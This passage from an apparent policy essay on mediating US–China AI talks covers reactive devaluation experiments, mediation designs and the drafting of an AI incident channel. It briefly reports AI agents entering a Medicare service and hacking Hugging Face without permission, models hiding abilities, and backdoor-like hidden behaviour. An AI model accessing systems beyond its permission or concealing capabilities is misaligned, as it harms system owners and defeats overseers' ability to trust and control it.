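Later results are more mixed. Hameiri, Nabet and colleagues, in *Paradoxical Thinking as a Conflict-Resolution Intervention*, found that exaggerated messages worked on people on the right, while ordinary contrary information tended to work better on centrists. *The paradoxical brain* reports a preregistered test that recorded the brain activity of hawkish Jewish Israelis as they took in accounts of the conflict. The exaggerated messages changed participants' recorded brain activity but not their reported political attitudes. Brain-imaging studies usually have small samples, so the researchers could have missed a modest change in attitudes.

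The technique can also fail if the message is not absurd enough. PsyPost's *The psychology of paradoxical thinking* describes recent experiments with texts in favour of legal prostitution. One text argued that prostitution gives women relatively easy money. The researchers meant this as a moderate exaggeration, but many participants agreed with it. A more extreme text shifted people's attitudes but did not directly change whether they signed a petition.

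### Reading an offer in a foreign language

*Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution* (Grant et al., 2022) found that people read a rival's offer less calmly and fairly in a foreign language than in their own. One might have expected the opposite, because people tend to react less emotionally to a foreign language.

The participants were Jewish Israelis who spoke Hebrew as their first language and had at least intermediate English. Each read a plan for Israeli–Palestinian security cooperation in either Hebrew or English, then rated from 1 to 9 how good it was for Israel and how much they agreed with it.

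| Experiment | People who rated the plan | Average in Hebrew | Average in English | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 307 | 5.93 | 4.86 | 0.54 |
| Second, preregistered | 411 | 4.82 | 4.33 | 0.23 |
| Third | 404 | 4.85 | 4.20 | 0.30 |

Participants rated the plan worse in the foreign language in all three experiments. The pooled difference was about a third of a standard deviation, or about a quarter without the first experiment. The language had no significant effect on how good participants thought the plan was for the Palestinians, so they weren't just giving lower numbers in English.

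The first experiment also varied whether the plan came from an Israeli or a Palestinian delegation, so it tested whether language changes the source effect. The Israeli plan scored 0.75 points higher than the Palestinian one in Hebrew and 0.64 points higher in English. The difference between these gaps is not statistically significant, but its standard error is about 0.45 points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large influence of language on the source effect.

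Using the reader's own language raised the rating of the Palestinian plan by 1.02 points and that of the Israeli plan by 1.13, so it seems to raise ratings in general rather than counteract reactive devaluation. It can still make an agreement possible, because an official who accepts any draft she rates above 5 can accept the other side's draft even if she still rates her own side's higher.

The same experiment gives a more recent estimate of the source effect, which averaged 0.69 points across the two languages, or about a third of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, the gap between the proposal's Reagan and Gorbachev versions in the pedestrian survey corresponds to about 1.4 standard deviations. The questions and the conflicts differed, but the difference in effect size supports the suspicion that the famous early result is unusually large.

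In the third experiment, Grant and colleagues tested whether feelings explained the effect of language. Participants who read the Palestinian plan in English reported more hatred (3.17 against 2.63) and less sympathy (3.91 against 4.37) than those who read it in Hebrew. These feelings statistically accounted for about half of the effect on ratings. But participants reported their feelings and ratings in the same session, so they may have felt worse because they disliked the plan. Hebrew is unlikely to have raised ratings by signaling goodwill, because it also raised them when the plan came from Israelis, who would be expected to use it.

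Other participants in the third experiment read a Palestinian account of the first intifada, an uprising that began in 1987. Language made no significant difference to how favourable to Israel they found it. People's reactions to a rival's history and to its offers can therefore change separately, so lessons about naive realism may not improve how people rate an offer.

A speaker's accent can also affect how people judge a proposal. In Grant's *The Impact of Communication Medium on Negotiation During Conflict* (2023), Jewish Israelis heard a Palestinian delegate present a plan in Hebrew. They rated the same plan as worse for Israel when he had a heavy Arabic accent than when he sounded nearly native, but a mild accent did not lower their ratings.

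People gave all of these ratings immediately after reading or hearing the plan, so the effect might fade as they study the terms. The first experiment's sample was also more left-wing, secular and educated than Israeli Jews in general. None of the experiments used Chinese, but a similar effect would disadvantage Chinese readers of an English draft and not American readers.

### Giving leaders a reason that the public accepts

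Most citizens will never read a draft agreement, but they can punish a leader who appears to give in. Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* (2018) reports the survey experiment described earlier, in which Chinese respondents considered an imagined conflict with Japan. They approved more of a leader who made concessions if he appealed to China's peaceful identity, accepted UN mediation, promised to use economic sanctions instead of force, or pointed out how a conflict would harm China's development. Approval fell when he yielded to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that such threats could make it harder for Chinese leaders to compromise, even if they wanted to.

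The result for UN mediation is encouraging for mediators, but it measures the leader's popularity, not how respondents rated the same text when it came from the UN rather than Japan. Some respondents may have expected a mediator to get China better terms, in which case mediation changed *V* as well as *C*. Beijing also favours the UN as a forum, so a mediator from a country allied with the United States might not help as much.

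Reasons that protect a leader who compromises don't necessarily change people's minds about the conflict. In an Israeli experiment with 255 participants, messages about the conflict's financial costs and its harm to mental health and the quality of democracy had almost no effect on support for conciliatory policies. Chinese respondents, however, rewarded a leader for mentioning economic costs. The countries and the conflicts differ, but people may also find it easier to excuse a compromise their leader has already made than to ask for one.

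More recent polling suggests room for such compromises in China. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) covers a survey of 2,506 mainland adults that described the public as "ready to deal but not back down". Respondents wanted the United States to treat China as an equal. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports on hypothetical Philippine proposals under which China would retreat from some claims in the South China Sea. A plurality of respondents supported negotiating if Manila reduced its military cooperation with the United States. Neither poll attributed the same proposal to different sources, so they can't show how much attribution to the Philippines reduced support.

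Samuel Chan and Quek tested how well the Chinese government can calm hostility towards a foreign rival. According to the University of Hong Kong, their national survey experiments used the government's own persuasion methods, which made citizens more likely to cooperate with the rival but did not always change how they felt about it.

The methods worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless those citizens could easily tell that the government was trying to persuade them. People often resist persuasion once they notice it, but patriotic citizens may have taken the government's effort as a sign of what a loyal person should do. If so, Beijing would have to endorse an AI agreement openly to win them over, and quiet hints in the press would be less effective.

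A government's earlier statements limit how far it can do this. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments in China in which citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had first explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out. A leader who has spoken vaguely therefore has more freedom to compromise later.

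Researchers have found similar results outside China. *To war or not to war* (2025) calls it a robust finding that leaders can reduce the domestic backlash when they back down. Shoko Kohama, Quek and Atsushi Tago ran experiments in Japan based on its real dispute with China. The strategies that protected a leader's standing at home also reduced the damage citizens thought he had done to the country's reputation. They generally did not reduce the damage abroad, so a strategy that satisfies voters may still leave the rival thinking it won.

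### What the rival can do to help

The two governments' messages to their own publics can conflict. Quek and Koo's "win frames", or claims of victory, made it easier for Beijing to back down in the trade war, but they could fail if Washington also claimed victory. Citizens who think only one country can win may decide that their own government is the one lying.

Both governments could then talk themselves out of a good agreement. Suppose that each leader values it at 2 and that accepting it costs each of them 1.5 at home, so both would accept. Claiming victory lowers a leader's own cost by 2 but raises the other leader's by 3. If both claim victory, each now faces a cost of

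1.5 − 2 + 3 = 2.5,

and both refuse. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that Americans react to Chinese boasting as Chinese citizens reacted to American boasting. Quek and Koo's finding concerns the Chinese side.

A rival can also deliberately make it easier for a leader to back down. In *Untying Hands*, Quek (2021) studied leaders who would lose face by retreating from a firm public position. He found that the opposing state could reduce the political damage of retreating by offering reassurance, framing retreat as the right thing to do, or making a counterthreat. The result for counterthreats is in tension with Quek and Johnston's finding that American threats lowered approval in China. A threat may give a leader an excuse to retreat in one dispute but humiliate him in another, so reassurance is probably the safer choice for an American negotiator.

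The rival could also make the first concession. Quek and Eddy Yeung ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in which one country cut tariffs and the other then responded. When the other country moved first, 67% to 72% of Americans and 77% to 84% of Chinese respondents approved of their own government giving something back, depending on how much it gave. Approval fell sharply in both countries when their own government had moved first and the rival gave back less than it had received.

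These results suggest that people can see value in what a rival gives them. But respondents were reacting to a tariff cut that had already happened, and people judging an offer also have to consider whether the rival will deliver. Tariffs are also easy to compare in dollars, while the two publics might disagree about whether an American warning about one AI model is a fair return for a Chinese warning about another.

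### Changing the presenter or asking for preferences first

A mediator can separate an offer from its author by delivering a draft while admitting that the rival wrote it, by concealing who wrote it, or by having both sides write it together. The evidence for reactive devaluation bears mainly on concealment, since pedestrians thought much better of the disarmament plan when they were told it came from unnamed analysts than when they were told it came from Gorbachev. But the pedestrians knew of no one with a reason to hide the plan's origin. An official who receives an anonymous draft from a mediator may assume that the rival wrote it and wonder why nobody will say so.

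An experiment could compare these options by giving four groups the same text. One group would hear that the rival wrote and delivered it. The other three would receive it from a mediator, who would name the rival as the author, decline to name anyone, or say that experts from both countries wrote it. If people rated the text higher when the mediator delivered it and named the rival as the author, the change of messenger would explain the gain. Researchers could then compare the other two groups with this one to measure any further gain from hiding the author or from joint authorship. Without that comparison, they could credit the mediator with an improvement that came from having one's own experts involved.

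Asking people what they want before anyone makes an offer could also help. An official who has rated immediate incident warnings at 7 out of 10 will notice if she is inclined to rate them 4 once China proposes them. She may also see the proposal as an answer to her own request. But a rival who learns how much she values the warnings can demand more in return for them.

Stating a preference in advance doesn't reliably prevent reactive devaluation. In Curhan, Neale and Ross's loan negotiation, having participants rate the proposals beforehand changed both how their liking shifted and how often they reached a deal. In the Stanford divestment dispute, however, students who had evaluated the plans in advance still valued the chosen one less after the announcement. Advance ratings might work better if officials had to look back at them and explain why they had changed their ratings.

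### How the remedies compare

The table lists the remedy with the best evidence first. It leaves out perspective-taking, which made Americans more willing to de-escalate but backfired among Chinese respondents.

| Remedy | Evidence | What changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the reader's own language | Three experiments with 1,122 people rating a plan, one of them preregistered | How people judged the offer | Helped both sides' drafts about equally |
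| Giving the public a good reason for a concession | Several survey experiments in China and Japan | The cost of accepting | Measured approval of leaders in a survey, not during months of criticism |
| Having the rival move first | Parallel experiments in the United States and China | The cost of making a concession in return | Concerned tariff cuts that had already happened |
| Exaggerating hawks' beliefs | A laboratory study and a campaign in one city, with mixed later results | Hawks' views of the conflict | No test of whether they rated a rival's offer higher |
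| Teaching people about naive realism | Three experiments by one team | Hawks' openness to the rival's history | No test on offers |
| Hiding the author behind a neutral name | The pedestrian survey | How people judged the offer | The neutral authors were not mediators |
| Stating preferences first | One negotiation experiment, and a campus survey that points the other way | How people judged the offer | Inconsistent results |

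A remedy for reactive devaluation should reduce the source effect, but few of these experiments were designed to measure whether it does. That takes at least four groups, because researchers have to compare the gap between the two authors with and without the remedy. As in the earlier comparison between countries, they would need roughly 780 people per group to detect a remedy that removes a 10-point gap. They would need about 3,100 per group, or some 12,400 people in each country, to detect one that halves it. The first language experiment had fewer than 90 per group.

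## Which mediation designs suit the AI talks

A mediator in the AI talks would have to decide who writes the first draft, who may change it and how much each government learns about its origin. Mediators in other disputes have made these decisions in different ways. Nobody seems to have tested any of their methods on an AI proposal, so the evidence comes from past negotiations and the experiments on authorship.

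### One text that neither side owns

The Harvard law professor Roger Fisher popularised the single negotiating text. The mediator first asks each side privately what it needs and why, without asking for proposals. She then writes a rough draft that commits neither side and asks each which parts would harm its interests. Neither side has to say what it would accept. She revises the draft in response to further criticism until she can't improve it, and only then asks both sides for a yes or a no.

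This design targets reactive devaluation, because neither side ever receives an offer from the other. It should also keep negotiators from growing attached to their own offers, as participants in the loan experiment did. It makes concessions less visible too. If a Chinese official drops his objection to a clause in the fourth draft, the Americans may never learn that he gave anything up.

President Jimmy Carter used the method at Camp David in September 1978 with the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin. Sadat opened with a plan so demanding that Begin took offence, but he had privately told Carter where he could give way. After several angry meetings, Carter kept the two leaders apart while his team wrote a draft. Carter revised parts of it with one legal adviser from each delegation. After 13 days and about 23 drafts, both leaders accepted the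 result, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty the following March.

Begin therefore read some Egyptian concessions in an American text. He might have valued them less if Sadat had offered them directly, but the agreement also had other causes. Egypt recovered the Sinai Peninsula, Israel made peace with its strongest Arab neighbour, and Washington gave both countries aid. Carter also put heavy pressure on Sadat when Sadat threatened to leave. A mediator without money or influence could follow the same steps and still fail.

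The method did less to resolve differences in construal. Carter believed that Begin had promised to build no new West Bank settlements during the talks on Palestinian self-rule, but Begin insisted that he had promised only a three-month freeze. The negotiators handled another disagreement better by recording it in a letter after the summit, in which Carter acknowledged that Israel would read "West Bank" as "Judea and Samaria". A similar letter could state that "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" cover the same events, but it would help only if the two governments had already agreed which events those were.

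### Drafting by outsiders or by both sides' experts

A third party can also put its own name on an agreement. The United States and Iran ended their hostage crisis in January 1981 without signing a joint document. Algerian diplomats carried messages between them, and Algeria then issued declarations setting out what both governments had promised. This made it easier for Iran's leaders to avoid appearing to make a deal with Washington.

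Drafting by a third party could therefore reduce both the source effect and the political harm of accepting. The closest experimental support comes from the pedestrian survey, in which a proposal was received much better when attributed to unnamed analysts than to Gorbachev, and from the Chinese public's approval of concessions made under UN mediation. Neither study tested a draft written by a mediator. Besides drafting, Algeria had its central bank hold about $8 billion of Iranian assets until the hostages were out of Iran, so each government could rely on the arrangement without trusting the other.

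Experts from the two countries could instead write a text together. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Brookings (2025) reports that participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, which limited how precisely they understood each other.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams started by comparing the definitions their own governments had published for six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", rather than by looking for common wording. Each team then compiled its own glossary. In February 2025 they proposed 20 more terms about AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

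Comparing the two sides' definitions of AI terms addresses naive realism more than reactive devaluation. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in this work, told China Daily that the aim was partly to understand "why we define things differently". Readers who see both definitions are less likely to assume that their own is the only natural one. The comparison can also reveal definitions that don't fit AI well. The Chinese team's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, but a model that finds software flaws is hard to classify this way.

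Two glossaries do not amount to an agreement on terms. In September 2026, after almost seven years of dialogue, participants from each side published proposals for avoiding AI crises. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that one participant, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", one of the dialogue's central subjects. He warned that without a shared definition, the two countries could use identical words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

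Experts may like a joint text more because they helped write it, but they still have to persuade officials at home who missed the meetings. Those officials may treat the text as the work of people too friendly to the other side, much as Israeli hawks distrusted a plan from their own dovish government. Having a few sceptical officials comment on early drafts would reduce this risk, though it would slow the work.

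### Letting the other side choose

A government can write several packages that it values about equally and let its rival pick one. This mainly targets reactance, because the rival makes the choice instead of having an option taken away. The students in the Stanford divestment dispute might have liked the university's plan better if they had chosen it themselves.

Geoffrey Leonardelli and colleagues tested menus of several equivalent offers in negotiation experiments published in 2019. People who opened with a menu tended to get better results than people who made a single offer, partly because recipients saw the menu as a sincere attempt to reach agreement. The experiments mostly simulated business deals, without the hostility of a conflict between states.

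A menu can help even an unbiased official. In the earlier example of a subject on which the two countries have much in common, a single Chinese draft had a 62.5% chance of being good for the United States. If China offered three drafts whose merits were independent, the chance that at least one was good would be

1 − (1 − 0.625)³ ≈ 95%.

On the more contested subject, three drafts would raise the chance only from 18% to about 45%. The official must also be able to recognise the good draft. The drafts' merits may not be independent, since a drafter could put the same loophole in all three.

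Offering a menu also reveals a side's priorities. If China valued a broad reporting duty with a three-day deadline as much as a narrow one with a two-hour deadline, offering both would show Washington how much speed China would trade for breadth. Washington might use that to bargain for more. Having a mediator collect the packages privately would reduce this problem.

### Matched steps without a text

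In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for reducing Cold War tension through unilateral steps. A government announces a series of small conciliatory acts and carries them out on schedule. It invites its rival to reciprocate but doesn't make the early steps conditional on a response. Each step should be easy to observe and too small to endanger the country. If the rival does reciprocate, the steps can grow larger. If it tries to exploit them, the government resists in proportion and leaves the offer open.

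Without a joint draft, a rival has no clauses to devalue, but it can still dismiss the acts themselves as propaganda, as Washington dismissed Gorbachev's test moratorium. A later exchange went better. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide. Gorbachev announced comparable cuts eight days later. Both governments wanted to secure such weapons as the Soviet Union weakened, so the method may have contributed little to the result. The exchange included no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its share.

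Small steps limit a government's losses if its rival never responds. Suppose a government plans ten steps and loses 1 point for each one that goes unanswered. It would lose 10 points by taking them all at once, but only 2 by taking them one at a time and stopping after two go unanswered. But Quek's experiments suggest that gestures that sacrifice little persuade few people, so the safest steps may also be the least convincing.

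This differs from the parallel safety work that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, because Osgood's larger steps depend on the rival's response. The AI talks could start with testing methods, which Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington could publish one method for detecting whether a model hides its abilities and invite Beijing to publish another.

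### Finding an author both governments accept

Designs that need an outside author are difficult because the two governments want different authors. On 28 September, three days after the White House announced the incident channel, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he also supported continued talks with Washington. The Trump administration rejects global rules, so putting the UN's name on a draft could make it more acceptable to Beijing but less acceptable to Washington.

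The UN's scientific panel on AI has the same problem, since the United States voted against appointing its members. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 with 40 members, who serve as individuals and assess evidence without prescribing policy. American officials could still use a definition the panel wrote, but they would probably have to leave out its source.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a wider base among AI researchers. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition in February 2026. The report reviews the risks of advanced AI and ways to manage them but does not recommend policies, so it is a better source for technical definitions than for a reporting deadline. The United States backed the first edition in 2025 but not the second, so even a summary of research is not politically neutral.

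The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and Western countries. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* quotes this warning in its case for crisis communications. The scientists also proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This proposal is specific enough to serve as an alert threshold, but neither government appears to have adopted it.

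Influence is hard to trace. Chinese officials and these scientists both want AI to remain under human control, but China's 2023 governance initiative had already used that language before the Beijing meeting. The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals included a military hotline and appeared less than two weeks before Bessent proposed incident alerts. AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals as of 17 September. Officials may have read them, but other experts had suggested similar channels months earlier.

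The governments of Singapore and Switzerland could help instead. Singapore has close economic ties with China and security ties with the United States. In 2025 it brought together researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks in Geneva and is due to host a global AI summit there in 2027. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland is known to have drafted terms for the incident channel. If Chinese officials share the preference for familiar mediators found in Abbe's review, they may value Singapore's familiarity with both governments more than a lack of ties to either.

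A mediator doesn't have to look neutral to everyone. At Camp David the United States was much closer to Israel than to Egypt, but Sadat accepted American mediation because he thought the United States could influence Begin and he wanted better relations with Washington. The AI talks are harder to mediate because the United States is a party and no outsider has comparable influence over both governments.

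The two governments could choose a mediator by elimination. If each could veto three names from a list of seven, at least one candidate would remain whom neither had vetoed. They could also appoint two people, one trusted by each government, to hold the text jointly. Either way, the hostile media effect makes complaints from both sides likely.

### AI mediators

An AI model could handle part of the drafting. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study of a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The group then criticized the statement that won a simulated vote, and the system revised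 it.

This method is similar to a single negotiating text but much faster. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. However, the human mediators were members of the public, not professionals. The participants also spoke for themselves, without government instructions, and had no reason to hide their real priorities.

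Andrew Konya and colleagues applied related methods to a real conflict. Between April and July 2024, about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in a process that combined language models with rankings that favoured statements popular on both sides. It produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. This is impressive so soon after the October 2023 attack, but peacebuilders are unusually willing to cooperate, and they didn't have to carry out a treaty.

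In the AI talks, the two sides would also have to agree on whose model to use. Beijing would have good reason not to type its private limits into an American company's system, and Washington wouldn't want to use a Chinese one. Each might also suspect that the other's model was biased toward its maker.

A language model can also judge a text differently depending on who it is told wrote it. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale (2025) asked four models, one of them from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to judge the same texts with different authors named. The models, including DeepSeek's, tended to agree less with a text when it was credited to a Chinese person. Newer models may behave differently, so negotiators could check by having a model rate the same draft twice, with the countries' names swapped the second time, and rejecting the model if its ratings changed. Removing the names would be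 simpler, though a model might recognise the author from the wording.

Both governments could also run a model with downloadable weights on an offline computer that their engineers had inspected. This would protect their secrets better but would not prove the model fair, since a developer can train in hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. A more cautious arrangement would have people do the drafting and use one American and one Chinese model to look for ambiguous phrases. If either model found two plausible meanings for a clause, the negotiators would have to say which they intended, so a biased model could waste their time but not decide the terms.

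### The precedent of the risk reduction centres

The incident channel is a good case for comparing the designs because the governments have agreed on its purpose but published few details. In November, EconoTimes reported that the researcher Christopher LaRoche thought the two governments still lacked shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He cited Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example.

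The American and Soviet governments agreed in September 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in their capitals. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted a more ambitious idea, a crisis centre staffed jointly by officials from both countries. The governments settled on separate national centres that exchanged written messages. The centres opened in 1988 and did not replace the leaders' hotline.

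No outsider mediated the talks, and Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had gotten the zero option adopted as American policy, helped lead the American side. Rivals can evidently write this sort of agreement without a mediator when both want it, so one is useful mainly if negotiations over an AI draft stall.

The centres first handled notices that older agreements already required for clearly defined events, such as certain missile launches. Later treaties required many more notifications. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 between 2011 and early 2023, about six a day. Staff therefore used the link routinely, and a message did not in itself signal a crisis.

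Routine use also makes it easier to admit a problem. Suppose a government would lose 50 if its rival mistook a malfunction for an attack, and an alert would prevent the mistake but cause embarrassment equal to a loss of 5. The government gains from sending the alert if the chance of a mistake is above 5 / 50, or 10%. If regular messages reduce the embarrassment to 1, it gains from sending the alert if that chance is above 2%.

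### Drafting the incident channel

After the May 2026 summit, Karson and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy research group, proposed a voluntary channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow declines in performance and would handle clearly hostile acts attributed to a state elsewhere.

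Two events from 2026 show how much the wording matters. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The Medicare intrusion would probably not meet Karson and Koh's definition, while the Hugging Face attack might. A Chinese official could reasonably want to know about both, because each involved AI entering a system without permission.

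The table gives one way of drafting the missing clauses under each design.

| Design | Definition of an incident | Threshold for an alert | Contact points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single negotiating text | A mediator drafts it from events that each side would want to hear about | Both sides criticise a trial deadline without proposing their own | The mediator lists what an office must be able to do, and each government names one |
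| Third-party draft | An outside body adapts an existing reporting template | The outside body proposes a scale of severity | The outside body could also relay messages |
| Joint expert draft | Experts compare how each side classifies past events | Experts agree on technical signs, such as a model copying itself to outside servers | Engineers on both sides already know each other |
| Menu of options | One government offers broad and narrow versions | Broad versions allow more time than narrow ones | The other government picks a civilian or a military link |
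| Matched steps | The meaning develops from the notices each side sends | Each government starts with events it is willing to disclose | Each opens an office and answers test messages |

Joint experts seem the best choice for writing the first draft of the definition of a reportable event. The US and Chinese teams could each classify the same 20 past or invented events as reportable or not, and predict the other team's answers. Suppose each team expected to disagree on ten events but they disagreed on only four. They could adopt wording that fits the other 16 and give the four to a mediator. The exercise would also reveal the sort of overestimated disagreement that Robinson and colleagues found. The 20 events should include a case of large-scale distillation, since the two governments already disagree about it.

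A third party could work faster from existing templates, but its choice of template would be political. Karson and Koh suggest three starting points: a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI Incident Database, and a framework from an American research centre. None of the three is Chinese, and China is not a member of the OECD. The third party could add China's 2025 emergency response plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

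A single negotiating text suits the reporting deadline because a government that proposes its own figure will reveal something about its readiness. The mediator could start with 24 hours and ask each side what would go wrong. American officials might answer that a cyberattack could spread much faster. Chinese officials might worry about having to report before they know the cause. A revised clause could require a short notice within two hours and a fuller account within three days.

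A 1971 US–Soviet agreement has useful wording for the short notice. The two governments promised to notify each other of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" allows a government to send a warning without admitting fault or finishing its investigation. A similar clause for AI would help most when an automated system has done something that looks like an attack.

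The governments would also have to decide whether the channel can carry accusations. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the nuclear centres for notices about cyber incidents, and in 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. That may have been sensible, but Chinese officials could become reluctant to answer AI alerts if they expected complaints about distillation through the same channel. Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of it.

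**Contact points.** In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI as part of their trade consultations, which involve officials who are not on call for technical emergencies. Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator, or the regulator could lead. A menu of options might help here, because Washington could accept either arrangement and let Beijing choose.

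Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline, while Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are more exposed to political shocks. They note that calls on an existing defence line require 48 hours' notice, far too slow for a fast-moving cyber incident. A civilian office could handle routine notices, with a separate line for events involving armed forces. Having two lines would create some confusion about which to use, so the experts' sample events should include a few borderline cases.

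The arrangement also needs to include companies, because their engineers will often learn of an incident before any official does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing. A two-hour duty to warn Beijing achieves little if an American developer waits a week to tell its own government. Preventing that delay requires domestic reporting rules, which a mediator between two governments can't write.

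A mediator also cannot make either government answer. Chinese officials did not take American calls after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the balloon incident in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. The clause could provide for an immediate acknowledgement and a substantive reply later. Junior staff might be able to send the acknowledgement without political approval, and weekly test messages would show whether they do.

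Verification remains the largest gap. American satellites could detect a Soviet missile launch, so Washington could tell if Moscow had failed to give the notice it promised. Neither government has a comparable way to detect an AI incident inside the other's laboratories. A mediator can draft an inspection clause or hold reports in confidence, but the governments would still have to admit the inspectors and develop tests that work.

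A channel also lasts only as long as both governments want to use it. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it stopped sending most of that treaty's notifications but said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. This suggests that the AI channel would be more likely to last as a separate agreement than as one clause of a larger deal on chips or trade.
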